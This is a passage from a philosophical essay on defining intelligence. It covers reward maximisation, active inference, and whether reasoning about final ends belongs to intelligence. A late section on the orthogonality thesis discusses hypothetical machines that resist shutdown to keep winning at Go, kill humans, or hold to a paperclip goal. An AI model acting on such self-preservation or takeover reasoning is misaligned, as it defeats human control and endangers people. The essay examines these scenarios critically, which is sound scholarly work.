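But most of what the agent learned can't have been in the reward. Choosing one of 54,000 possibilities takes less than 16 bits of information. A policy that chose among the agent's six actions using only its position on the grid would need about 93 bits, and the real policies also depended on hunger and the boxes. The search supplied a small but valuable hint, that opening boxes is worthwhile, and the agent learned the rest. This estimate leaves out the researchers' choice of which features the reward could use, so it overstates how much the agent contributed, though probably not by enough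 to change the conclusion.

The main reply to the objection is that evolution produced rewards without any intelligence. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) models this process. Each simulated agent inherits a reward function from its parent and learns from it for the rest of its life. Nobody compares or selects the agents. Their age and energy determine when they reproduce or die, and rewards that help the population grow should become more common. This also answers the worry that every reward needs a designer with a goal, who would need a reward of her own, and so on. In nature the series ends with survival and reproduction, which don't have to be anyone's goal.

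The reply shows that reward functions need not come from an intelligent designer. But evolution shaped brains, bodies and instincts at the same time as rewards, so the reply doesn't show that learning from reward was enough to produce animal intelligence. An engineer copying the whole process would also have to simulate an enormous number of lives.

These results also weaken the claim that almost any simple reward will do. The rewards in Singh and colleagues' experiments were simple, but small changes to the thirst penalty greatly changed the agent's fitness. A defender can answer that their agent was a very weak learner, and that the choice of reward should matter less as learners improve, as it did for birds that could plan further ahead. This is a reasonable answer for the powerful agents Silver and colleagues have in mind, as long as the reward expresses what the designer wants. But in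 a world much larger than any agent, even a powerful learner will have limits, and its designer may still have to find a reward that suits those limits.

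## Active inference as a rival to reward maximisation

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a theory, active inference, in which animals can manage without rewards. If he is right, nobody has to explain where their reward functions come from. In active inference, an agent perceives and acts to minimise one quantity, its free energy, and its preferences are part of what it expects to observe. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel claimed in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009) that they could teach an agent complicated behaviour without any notion of reward, value or utility.

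### Surprise and free energy

Active inference starts from the fact that a living thing can exist only in a limited range of states. A fish out of water, for example, soon dies. To survive, an organism has to avoid states that are very improbable for its kind.

In information theory, surprise measures how improbable an observation o is. It equals −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the agent's model of the world gives to o. An observation with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. Surprise in this technical sense differs from the feeling of surprise. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) gives the example of someone who sees a pink elephant in the room. She is astonished, but "there is a pink elephant" may still be the interpretation that minimises technical surprise.

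An agent usually can't calculate its surprise, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it observes. It can calculate its free energy, which is never lower than its surprise:

F = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(o, x)], summed over every hidden state x

- o is the observation.
- x is a hidden state, something in the world that the agent can't observe directly.
- q(x) is the probability that the agent currently gives to x, so q is its belief.
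- p(o, x) is the probability that the agent's model gives to o and x occurring together.

The same quantity can be written as

F = −ln p(o) + D[q(x) ‖ p(x | o)]

Here p(x | o) is the probability of x given the observation o, calculated from the agent's model by Bayes' rule. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise, so free energy equals surprise only when the agent's belief about x is exactly p(x | o).

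Suppose the can-collecting robot can't observe its battery level, but has a warning light that comes on 90 per cent of the time when the battery is low and 10 per cent of the time when it is high. The robot's model gives a high battery a probability of 0.9. If the light comes on and the robot doesn't change its belief, its free energy is 2.08. If it follows Bayes' rule, it now considers high and low equally likely, and its free energy falls to 1.71. This is perception, and it can't lower free energy any further, because 1.71 is the surprise of seeing the light. The robot can lower it further by acting. If it recharges and the light goes off, its free energy falls to 0.20 once it has updated its belief again.

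The robot's expectation of a high battery charge therefore works as a goal. A robot that expected a low charge would have a reason to drain its battery. Friston and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated agent whose model predicted that it would move along a Lorenz attractor, a looping path that never repeats. Without action, the agent would have drifted to a standstill. But it acted to make its predictions come true, so it followed the path and returned to it when the researchers pushed the agent.

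Friston and colleagues then turned to the mountain-car problem, a standard test in reinforcement learning. A car has to park halfway up the side of a valley, but its engine is too weak to climb there directly. The car first has to drive away from its target and up the opposite slope to gain momentum, as the later paper *What is value* explains. Friston and colleagues gave the agent expectations about how the car would move, and its actions fulfilled them. According to their abstract, the resulting policies reproduced those found by reinforcement learning.

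This shows that an agent can behave well without receiving a reward signal. But the researchers still told the agent where to park, by specifying the policy they wanted through a probability distribution over "desired states".

### Expected free energy and the two doors

An agent that plans has to evaluate observations it hasn't made yet. Since about 2015, most work on active inference has used expected free energy for this. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write it in a form that separates what the agent wants from what it can learn:

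G(π) = −Σ q(o | π) ln C(o) − Σ q(o | π) D[q(x | o, π) ‖ q(x | π)], with both sums over every possible observation o

- π is a plan, which in this theory is usually a fixed sequence of actions.
- q(o | π) is the probability that the agent gives to observing o if it follows the plan.
- C(o) is the agent's preference for o, expressed as a probability. The preferences over all possible observations add up to 1.
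- q(x | π) is what the agent expects to believe about the hidden state before the observation.
- q(x | o, π) is what it would believe afterwards.

The first part of G is the preference term, which is low when the plan is likely to bring about preferred observations. The second part subtracts the expected information gain, which is how much the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs. The agent adds up G over the steps of each plan and looks for the plan with the lowest total.

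An agent plays a game with two doors. In each round, the good door hides a prize with a probability of 0.8 and the bad door with a probability of 0.2. The agent thinks each door is equally likely to be the good one. It has two steps and may open only one door. It can use the other step to wait or to read a sign that names the good door. At each step, its preferences assign a probability of 2/3 to getting a prize and 1/3 to not getting one, and it has no preference about what the sign says.

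If the agent opens a door at random, it has an even chance of a prize, so the preference term is −(0.5 × ln 2/3 + 0.5 × ln 1/3) = 0.75. Finding a prize would also raise the probability that this is the good door from 0.5 to 0.8, and finding none would lower it to 0.2. Either change is worth 0.19. If the agent reads the sign instead, it is certain to get no prize on that step, so the preference term is −ln 1/3 = 1.10. But the sign removes all its uncertainty, which is worth ln 2, or 0.69.

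| What the agent considers | Preference term | Expected information | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a door (this step only) | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Reading the sign (this step only) | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Opening a door, then waiting | 1.85 | 0.19 | 1.66 |
| Reading the sign, then opening the good door | 1.64 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

The agent reads the sign whether it looks one step ahead or two. The last row assumes that it can plan to do whatever the sign indicates, which some versions of the theory don't allow.

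A reward maximiser that gets 1 for a prize and looks only one step ahead opens a door, because guessing has an expected reward of 0.5 and reading the sign has an expected reward of 0. If it looks two steps ahead, it too reads the sign, because reading and then following it has an expected reward of 0.8. It needs no separate term for information, because the sign's value is already included in the higher chance of a prize.

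The two theories can lead to different choices when information has no further use. Suppose the agent has only one step left and hasn't opened a door. The reward maximiser opens one. The active inference agent compares the first two rows of the table and reads the sign, giving up an even chance of a prize to learn something it can never use. With stronger preferences of 0.9 for a prize and 0.1 for none, G is 1.01 for opening a door and 1.61 for reading, so it opens a door. It makes this switch once a prize is more than about 2.7 times as probable in its preferences as no prize.

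A designer could produce the same information-seeking behaviour in a reward maximiser by adding a reward for curiosity. Supporters of active inference think their theory has an advantage because the information term follows from it, while reinforcement learning researchers add such rewards by hand.

### Does the information term follow from free energy?

The usual argument for expected free energy is that an agent that minimises free energy now must expect to go on doing so, and should therefore choose plans with low free energy in the future. Millidge and colleagues accept this reasoning but deny that it leads to expected free energy. They construct what they consider the natural extension of free energy to future observations, which is still an upper bound on surprise. Its information term has the opposite sign to the one in expected free energy, so an agent that minimised it would pursue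 its preferences while exploring as little as possible.

Ordinary free energy includes a penalty for changing beliefs, because a good explanation of an observation should depart from earlier beliefs no more than necessary. When the same penalty applies to future observations, it discourages the agent from making observations that would change its beliefs.

Millidge and colleagues then show that expected free energy equals this natural extension minus the expected information gain. The drive to explore is therefore present "by construction" and needs its own justification. They also find that minimising expected free energy can move an agent further from the expected surprise of its observations, a quantity the original theory says it should reduce.

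"Whence the Expected Free Energy?" proposes replacing expected free energy with the free energy of the expected future, which measures how far the agent's predicted future is from its desired one. The new quantity keeps the term that rewards gaining information and adds a reason to seek out situations with less certain outcomes. When the observations are already known, it reduces to ordinary free energy, so an agent could use one quantity for both perception and planning. This doesn't settle whether it is the right measure of a good plan, because it assumes that the agent wants to match a desired future instead of deriving that aim from the need to stay alive.

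Later work has not settled the matter. *Reframing the expected free energy* tries to derive four ways of writing expected free energy from a single definition. In one setting, it finds that only a limited class of preferences over observations is compatible with the agent's model of how the world produces those observations. In another, it finds a justification for only two of the four versions.

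These results remove much of expected free energy's claimed advantage over a reward with a curiosity bonus, because in both cases a researcher has decided that information is worth having. Expected free energy may still be a good guide to action.

### The dark room

Critics have long objected that an agent that wanted to avoid surprise would find a dark, empty room and stay there, because nothing would happen to surprise it. In the 2009 paper, Friston and colleagues answered that this is "a nice description of going to bed", but that the agent can't stay there indefinitely, because it will eventually become hungry or dehydrated, and those states are surprising.

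Friston, Thornton and Clark give a fuller reply, written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist, Friston, distinguishes two quantities. H(s) measures how varied the agent's sensations are, and is very low in a dark room. H(s | m) is the agent's average surprise given its model m, which the agent should minimise according to the theory. An agent whose model predicts a rich and changing environment will find a dark room surprising and leave as soon as it can.

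Suppose a squirrel can have 21 sensations: darkness and 20 forest scenes. Its model gives darkness a probability of 2 per cent during the day and divides the rest equally among the scenes. A cave beetle can have the same sensations, but its model gives darkness 90 per cent.

| Place | Variety of sensations | Squirrel's average surprise | Beetle's average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
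| Forest, with all scenes equally common | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.3 |

The squirrel does better in the forest, although its sensations vary much more there. The beetle should stay in the dark, as real cave animals do.

This defeats the objection in its simple form. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith nevertheless repeats it in a recent book, concluding that perception and action must have some point besides reducing surprise. A review of the book *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* answers him in the same way, that surprise always depends on the model of a particular species or individual.

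The theorist, Chris Thornton, had anticipated this answer and saw a dilemma in it. If surprise depends only on how often sensations occur, the theory makes a definite but absurd prediction. If the agent can have any model, the dark room is no longer a problem, but the theory seems "true by definition", because whatever an animal does, we can say its model predicted it. Friston largely accepts this. He says that dark-room agents "can only exist if they can exist", and that the tautology is deliberate, like the one in natural selection. The philosopher, Andy Clark, likes that the theory unifies many phenomena but worries that it may be too accommodating to explain how a human mind in particular works.

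Learning makes the problem worse. A squirrel shut in a dark shed for a month has good evidence that it will see darkness tomorrow. If its expectations came only from the evidence, it would stop being surprised and lose its reason to escape. Someone who had been hungry for weeks would come to expect hunger and stop looking for food. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* avoids this by allowing some expectations to be innate, such as those that make low blood sugar or dehydration surprising.

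That is a plausible answer, but an expectation that no evidence can change functions as a desire rather than a forecast. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* supports this reading by comparing agents with and without preferences. The agent with the lowest free energy is the one whose beliefs best fit the world and, when preferences are included, that also gets what it prefers. Preferences are therefore added separately, and minimising free energy doesn't determine what they should be.

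### Turning a reward into a preference

Silver and colleagues briefly discuss free energy as an alternative to reward. They accept that minimising surprise may produce several natural abilities, but argue that it doesn't produce an intelligence that can be directed towards "a broad diversity of different goals". It might therefore miss abilities that a particular goal requires, such as the tactics for checkmate or the social skills for finding a mate.

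This would be a strong objection if an agent could want only to stay in its usual states. A Pacific salmon swims up a river, spawns and dies, which is a poor way of remaining a salmon. But the theory lets us choose the preferences, and there is a standard way of making them express a reward. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, define the preference for a state s as

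C(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Σ exp(βR(s′)), with the sum over every possible state s′

R(s) is the reward in state s, and dividing by the sum makes the preferences add up to 1. The number β (beta) determines how strongly the agent prefers higher rewards. A chess program that gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss has the following preferences.

| β | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
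| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | less than 0.01% |

Taking logarithms gives −ln C(s) = −βR(s) + a constant, so the least surprising states are those with the highest reward. The same holds for a sequence of states, because the preference for the sequence is the product of the preferences for its states, and its reward is the sum of their rewards. A suitable reward can direct a program with these preferences towards checkmate, and a different reward would direct it elsewhere. The conversion therefore answers Silver and colleagues' objection as they state it.

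It doesn't make the two kinds of agent identical, however. When an agent can observe everything, its expected free energy is the divergence between the states it predicts and the states it prefers, which is lowest when the two distributions are the same. Suppose β is 1 and the program must choose between a certain win and a lottery that gives wins, draws and losses in exactly the proportions in the table. The divergence is 0.41 for the certain win and 0 for the lottery, so the program chooses the lottery and loses 9 per cent of the time, whereas a reward maximiser would take the certain win.

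As β grows, this oddity disappears. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward of any action sequence. If several sequences tie, the agent keeps its options open, as they describe it, by picking one that makes its possible future states as varied as it can and, when it can't observe everything, makes its observations informative.

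With a moderate β, active inference resembles the kind of reinforcement learning that rewards agents for keeping their choices somewhat random. *Decision, Inference, and Information*, a December 2025 paper, shows that the two produce the same policy if the active inference agent starts with no preference between actions. So active inference may differ less from this branch of reinforcement learning than the branches of reinforcement learning differ from each other.

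### How far ahead the equivalence holds

An agent can sometimes get more reward by waiting to see what happens before each choice than by following the best fixed sequence of actions. Da Costa and colleagues therefore compared two versions of active inference with backward induction, which always finds a reward-maximising policy if the agent knows the rewards and the probabilities. Backward induction starts with the last decision, finds the best action in every situation the agent might then face, and uses the results to work out the decision before it.

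Standard active inference evaluates complete sequences of actions, then chooses the opening action with the most support from good sequences. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the limit of strong preferences, this method maximises reward when the agent plans one step ahead. This is not guaranteed for longer horizons.

Suppose that, in the two-door example, reading the sign now reduces the payoff by a tenth of a prize. The best policy is still to read it and follow its advice, which is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, while guessing is worth 0.5. But the standard version evaluates sequences such as "read the sign, then open the left door", which is worth only 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 because the sign may well point to the other door. The information term favours reading, but if the agent's preferences are strong enough, the term is too small to change the choice, and the agent guesses.

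A newer version, sophisticated inference, solves this problem. The agent works out what it would do after each possible observation, assuming that it will then choose the action with the lowest expected free energy. It can therefore plan to open whichever door the sign indicates. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the same limit, this version maximises reward over any finite number of steps, because it becomes the same as backward induction.

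The proofs assume that the agent knows how its actions affect the world, knows the reward function, and draws exactly the right conclusions from its observations. Practical versions of sophisticated inference usually approximate those conclusions, so they may not achieve the best possible reward. The theorem shows only that active inference can match a method that reinforcement learning researchers already use, so it gives active inference no advantage in this setting.

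### As elastic as reward

We can also convert preferences into rewards. If an agent's preferences C(s) give every state a probability above zero, the reward R(s) = ln C(s) produces those preferences when β is 1. We can therefore restate any explanation based on rewards in terms of preferences, and vice versa, except where it involves the value of information or of keeping options open.

So active inference inherits the main weakness of explaining behaviour by reward, because some preference distribution fits any behaviour, just as some reward does.

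Active inference also shares some of the limits on what a reward can express. In Da Costa and colleagues' construction, the preference for a sequence of states is the product of separate preferences for each state. Like a Markov reward, it therefore can't describe what the tourist with her two museums wants unless the state includes where she has been.

The strongest argument for treating active inference as a separate theory is that it explains why an animal has its preferences. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (2011) argues that surprise doesn't have to be learned, because being a particular kind of agent already determines which states are surprising. This works fairly well for body temperature and blood sugar, where homeostatic rewards give much the same account. It works less well for salmon, whose preferences make sense only if we consider their offspring. It doesn't apply to a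 chess program, because losing every game wouldn't make it a different program.

### Tests against reinforcement learning

To find out which theory describes people better, researchers have to test cases where the predictions differ. Da Costa and colleagues cite evidence that people don't simply maximise reward, since they explore, sometimes at random and sometimes to learn something in particular, and like to keep their options open. But Da Costa and colleagues also point out that people who want as much reward as possible could behave this way, because exploring usually brings more reward later. A better test would offer people the sign when they have only one step left. If they often gave up a chance of the prize to read it, that would count against a model in which they care only about prizes, although a defender of the reward theory could still say that they found the answer rewarding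 in itself.

Artificial agents can be compared by how much reward they collect. Da Costa and colleagues report that active inference has often matched or outperformed reinforcement learning, with a clear advantage in several tasks where the environment kept changing. Most of these tasks were small. The researchers name scale as an outstanding problem because the number of possible plans grows quickly. An agent also needs a good model of its world, and methods for learning the structure of such a model were still immature. Both problems also affect reinforcement learning agents that plan with a model, but other reinforcement learning methods don't need one.

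In 2025 the company VERSES AI presented AXIOM, a program that treats the image on a screen as a set of moving objects, learns how they interact, and uses expected free energy to plan. VERSES tested it on ten simple video games, with only 10,000 steps of experience in each, and reported that it did as well as or better than two established reinforcement learning programs, DreamerV3 and BBF. Reinforcement learning programs often need millions of steps.

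VERSES has a commercial interest in the result, however, because it sells products based on active inference. Friston was its chief scientist, and its own researchers designed the games. AXIOM also started by assuming that the world consists of objects that move and collide. That suits these games very well, and its competitors had no such head start, so AXIOM's success may be due more to this assumption than to expected free energy. And AXIOM did use rewards, since it learned to predict the points in each game and planned to get them. A fairer test would compare AXIOM with a reward maximiser that has the same model of objects and lacks only the information term, on games chosen by an independent group.

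## Does the definition leave out reasoning about ends?

The agents in reinforcement learning and active inference start with a goal set by a designer, by evolution or by a researcher's choice of preferences. In most of these models, the agent never evaluates whether that goal is worth pursuing, as people sometimes do. A lawyer may spend years trying to become a partner in her firm and then conclude that partnership isn't worth having. If she reaches that conclusion by thinking hard and well, a definition of intelligence that covers only her planning seems to leave something out.

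A final end is something we want for its own sake and not as a means to something else. The objection to McCarthy's definition has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligent people criticise and revise their final ends.
2. Doing this well is an exercise of intelligence.
3. A definition in terms of achieving goals gives no credit for it.
4. Therefore, the definition is too narrow.

The lawyer's case doesn't prove that people revise their final ends. She may have wanted partnership only for the money and learned that it paid less than she thought, which would mean she corrected a mistake about means. But people also lose religious faith, or come to care about animals they used to ignore, and these look like changes in what they want for its own sake. Defenders of McCarthy can accept that such changes happen and still deny that reasoning produces them.

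### Reason as the servant of desire

In 1739, the Scottish philosopher David Hume called reason the slave of the passions. He thought reason can discover facts and causes, but only desire can supply an aim. A desire can be called unreasonable only loosely, when it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that don't work. Hume accepted that, on this view, it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger.

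Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001) gives the modern version of this doctrine, which is that the choice of means can be more or less rational but the ends can't. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon held it too. In a passage from *Reason in Human Affairs* that Smus quotes in his reading notes, Simon calls reason "wholly instrumental" and says it can at best tell us how to get somewhere, never where to go.

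Simon's account of his own life fits this less well. He compared living to walking through a maze. The profile *Herbert Simon* quotes him as writing that our goals are often vague and "do not guide the search so much as emerge from it". If so, thinking helps to produce our goals, even if it can't prove them right.

Instrumentalists can also criticise ends more than Hume's slogan suggests. Fehige proposes, roughly, that a person desires something if picturing it fully and vividly would please her. A plumber concentrating on a dripping tap still wants his children to be happy, because he would be glad if he thought about it. On this account, people can be wrong about what they want. The lawyer may never have pictured a partner's working week in any detail, and when she does, she may feel only dread. She has then learned a fact about her own desires, which is the kind of thing Hume thought reason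 could discover.

The best-known application of instrumentalism to AI is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a brilliant machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

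Hume's theory of motivation can support the thesis, but the thesis doesn't depend on it. Bostrom argues that even if some beliefs can motivate action by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

Bostrom also discusses an imaginary man whom the philosopher Derek Parfit described in 1984. This man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild headache on Wednesday, and when Tuesday comes he suffers like anyone else. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but says the man needn't be unintelligent, since he could be excellent at prediction and planning.

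The orthogonality thesis can't refute the objection to McCarthy, because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which excludes the disputed ability to judge ends. In *Arguing orthogonality published form*, Stuart Armstrong suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word, because "intelligence" has too many other connotations. Someone who thinks intelligence includes judging ends can still accept the thesis as a claim about efficiency.

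### Deliberating about ends

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, seems to agree with Hume when he says that "We deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor considers how to heal, not whether to. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that this reading conflates two ways of serving an end. Some things serve an end by causing it, as a cloak causes warmth. Others serve it by being part of it, as an evening with old friends is part of what makes a holiday good, so having them already partly achieves the end.

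If deliberation covers the parts of an end as well as the means to it, the doctor can deliberate about what healing consists of. With a dying patient, she has to decide whether healing now means a longer life or less pain. Wiggins takes Aristotle to hold that discovering and specifying the end is, among other things, an intellectual problem.

In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) develops this into a general method. Suppose a man wants to be a good father and decides that this means being home for dinner on weekdays. He has replaced a vague end with a more definite one, which Richardson calls specification. He didn't deduce the new end, since the idea of a good father implies nothing about dinner, and he didn't choose it as a tool for producing good fatherhood. Specification is possible because our ends aren't strict universal rules, so we can add conditions and exceptions without giving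 them up.

The obvious worry is that the father could specify the end however he liked. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson answers that a person's other ends limit the choice. If the father works nights at a hospital and also wants to be a good nurse, breakfast may suit him better than dinner. Richardson also tries to answer, with realistic examples, a more practical doubt that ordinary people never deliberate as far as an ultimate end. This doubt has little force, because the father can reason well about what being a good father involves without having any theory of his highest good.

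Large organisations also have to work out what their goals are. Millgram's *Specificationism* (2012) begins with Aramis, a French transport system of small automatic cars. Government bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs on it in the 1970s and 1980s, but it never carried the public. Even very good engineers can waste years on a project if nobody settles what it is for.

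Aurel Kolnai went further in his 1962 paper *Deliberation is of Ends*. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* attributes to him the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. On this view, working out which train reaches Vienna first is reasoning about facts, which somebody with no wish to travel could do just as well. Reasoning becomes practical only when a person decides whether to go. This reverses Hume's picture, but it doesn't help the objection much, because a defender of McCarthy can reply that intelligence is the reasoning about facts.

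In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Christine Korsgaard argues against instrumentalism that "take the means to your ends" can't be the only rule of practical reason. Suppose a man says he wants to stop smoking and then lights a cigarette. If his end is simply whatever he wants most at that moment, it is the cigarette, and he has taken the means to it. On that view, nobody could ever break the rule. To say that he failed to take the means to his end, we have to treat not smoking as his end in a stronger sense, as something he has committed himself to. Wallace (2001) explains that for Korsgaard, choosing an end means accepting a general principle about what gives one reason to act, so reason is involved in having ends at all.

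Stephen Finlay draws the opposite conclusion in *Against All Reason?*. He holds that a genuine rule of reason must be one that we can reasonably expect people to follow and that they could break. He finds no version of the instrumental rule that meets both conditions, so he denies that there is such a rule and argues that our desires explain why we are drawn to the means to our ends.

McCarthy's definition doesn't depend on who is right here, because it measures an ability and doesn't require anyone to do anything. A chess program that blunders has done badly at winning, whether or not it has broken a rule of reason. But Korsgaard does show that we can't rate the smoker without first deciding which end is his. We can't tell that from his behaviour, just as we couldn't tell what the woman who kept losing at chess to her neighbour was aiming for from hers.

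The hardest case for instrumentalists may be learning to value something new, which Agnes Callard discusses in her 2018 book *Aspiration*. A student signs up for a music course because she wants to appreciate classical music, which now mostly bores her. Her existing aims would explain this if she only wanted a good grade, but she is trying to acquire a value she can't yet fully grasp, and she knows that her present reasons for wanting it are inadequate. An instrumentalist can answer that she already has a goal, to become a person who loves music. Bostrom lists such goals among the reasons an agent might deliberately change its final goals. The instrumentalist's answer explains why she enrolls, but it explains less well why she keeps correcting her idea of what she is after as she learns to listen.

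### Müller and Cannon on two notions of intelligence

This old dispute became important for AI when people began to argue that superintelligent machines might wipe out humanity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals. They think each premise is true on some reading of "intelligence", but no single reading makes both true.

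The premise about goals uses instrumental intelligence, the kind Legg and Hutter set out to measure. Müller and Cannon argue that the premise about losing control needs general intelligence, because a machine that only finds good moves in Go would never consider its power supply. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game that affect whether it wins. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes and may decide to lose one battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point isn't to win.

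They then imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo and list thoughts it might have. Those who fear such a machine suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even that it should kill all humans to improve its chances, but not that it would conclude "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." Müller and Cannon find this line arbitrary. They ask why a machine that can realise that its power supply matters would not also realise that it should reflect on its goals.

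In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that a machine could reflect on its goals and would usually keep them. Suppose a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a criterion to compare the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. By that criterion, switching is nearly always a bad idea.

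He also thinks Müller and Cannon use "accessible" in two senses, sometimes meaning that an agent can consider a thought and sometimes that it can accept it. A superintelligent Go player can consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, but it rejects the claim because, for an agent that cares only about Go, "negative utility" just means fewer wins. A more intelligent agent is less likely to accept some claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

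The reply is convincing for a machine with one sharply defined final goal. Müller and Cannon are right that a mind able to take a wider view of its task could also take a wider view of its goals, but that doesn't mean it would change them. The standard argument requires only the ability to plan widely, so their charge of ambiguity doesn't defeat it.

Häggström admits that his reasoning would fail if what he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order were true. This is the combined claim that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent who knows them will act on them. He doubts the combination but doesn't rule it out. He also mentions an intermediate possibility, suggested by Armstrong, in which reflection leads agents to one of several stable goals, depending on where they start.

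He is less convincing about people. He suggests that our flexibility about goals may come from confusion about what we want, and that a drug addict who robs his mother for his next dose is among the people who come closest to a machine's dedication. The addict's dedication is no evidence that his mind works better than the lawyer's.

Some later discussion concerns how much the orthogonality thesis claims. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) separated a weak version, on which almost any pair of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment, from a strong one, on which almost any pair is possible in every environment. Häggström describes a counterexample to the strong version. A paperclip maximiser is captured by a more powerful machine that wants to preserve ecosystems. The captor offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the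 maximiser adopts the same goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if not. The maximiser gives up its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Bostrom's arguments show only that intelligent machines with terrible goals are possible, and that people then treat such machines as likely.

Even if an agent can be highly intelligent without revising its ends, revising them well may still be part of intelligence. Similarly, a man with severe amnesia can be a brilliant mathematician, but we still count memory among the abilities that make up intelligence.

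### Grass, a good life and an impossible instruction

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on well-kept lawns. He supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls calls him "otherwise intelligent", and concludes that if he can't enjoy anything else, a good plan of life for him will centre on counting grass.

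McCarthy's definition gives the right result about the grass-counter's mathematics. It also lets us distinguish a grass-counter who has tried music, friendship and travel and found them all dull from one who has never considered doing anything else. The second man seems to be missing something, but an instrumentalist can say what it is without criticising his end. If he wants to enjoy himself, he hasn't looked for better ways to do so. If he wants only to count grass, and wouldn't care about other pleasures even if he knew about them, his mistake is much harder to identify. We may pity him, but his performance in I.Q. tests, chess and mathematics would give us no reason to call him stupid.

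People are more often unsure what they want. A forty-year-old nurse with some savings asks what a good life would be for her. *Deliberation, rationality, and reasoning* (2016) argues that a person has to keep reflecting on her own goals and can't take them from outside, so nobody else can answer the question for her. She has no utility function for whole lives, and perhaps no common measure for the things that matter in them. She thinks a good life would include making things with her hands, so she considers moving to the coast to paint, but then remembers that her mother depends on her. She settles on evening classes and finds that she loves the company but not the painting.

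This reasoning can go well or badly. She could have forgotten her mother, or never tested her fantasy about painting. Elijah Millgram's dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, treats attention to pleasure as a way to find out what is desirable in itself, and the evening classes gave her that kind of evidence. She also used memory, imagination and comparison, which McCarthy would surely have counted as computation. She can't achieve a good life without some idea of what it would be. Making a vague end precise is therefore part of the ability to achieve it, and so part of intelligence under the definition.

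The same goes for a machine. If someone tells the can-collecting robot to keep the office tidy, it must first work out whether a half-full cup on a desk counts as untidy. The person who gave the instruction can check the robot's interpretation, but nobody can check the nurse's, so she could make her goal easy to achieve by deciding that a good life is whatever she already has.

An incoherent goal is harder for the definition to handle. Suppose a university tells a program to allocate 100 places so that every applicant has the same chance and each of two regions gets 50 places. The north has 900 applicants and the south has 100.

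| Rule | Places for the north | Places for the south | Chance for a northerner | Chance for a southerner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 90 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| Equal places | 50 | 50 | 5.6% | 50% |

No allocation satisfies both rules. One program searches forever. Another proves that the task is impossible, explains why, and proposes 70 places for the north and 30 for the south. Neither achieves the goal, so if we take the goal literally and give no credit for coming close, the definition rates them equally, even though the second is obviously more intelligent.

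Millgram argues that learning what we really want can show that our desires are incompatible, and that we are then rationally required to revise them. An instrumentalist can agree that reasoning can reveal the conflict but deny that it can show which rule the university should relax. He can also explain why the second program is better, since the university presumably wants a fair allocation and stated both rules to get one. This explanation depends on a further goal behind the instruction. If an agent wanted only to satisfy both rules, proving them incompatible would achieve nothing for it.

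### Does revising an end always serve a higher one?

Instrumentalists often argue this way. Whenever someone seems to revise a final end by reasoning, they say, she is really serving a more basic end. On their view, the lawyer gives up partnership for the sake of happiness, which was her final end all along.

This is often true, and it probably explains most cases in which people say they have reconsidered their values. But it can also be made to fit any case, because we can always invent a higher end afterwards, just as we can always find a reward that fits what an agent did. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so never had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal was something like "maximise paperclips until you find a worthier goal". He later conceded that this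 answer is somewhat circular.

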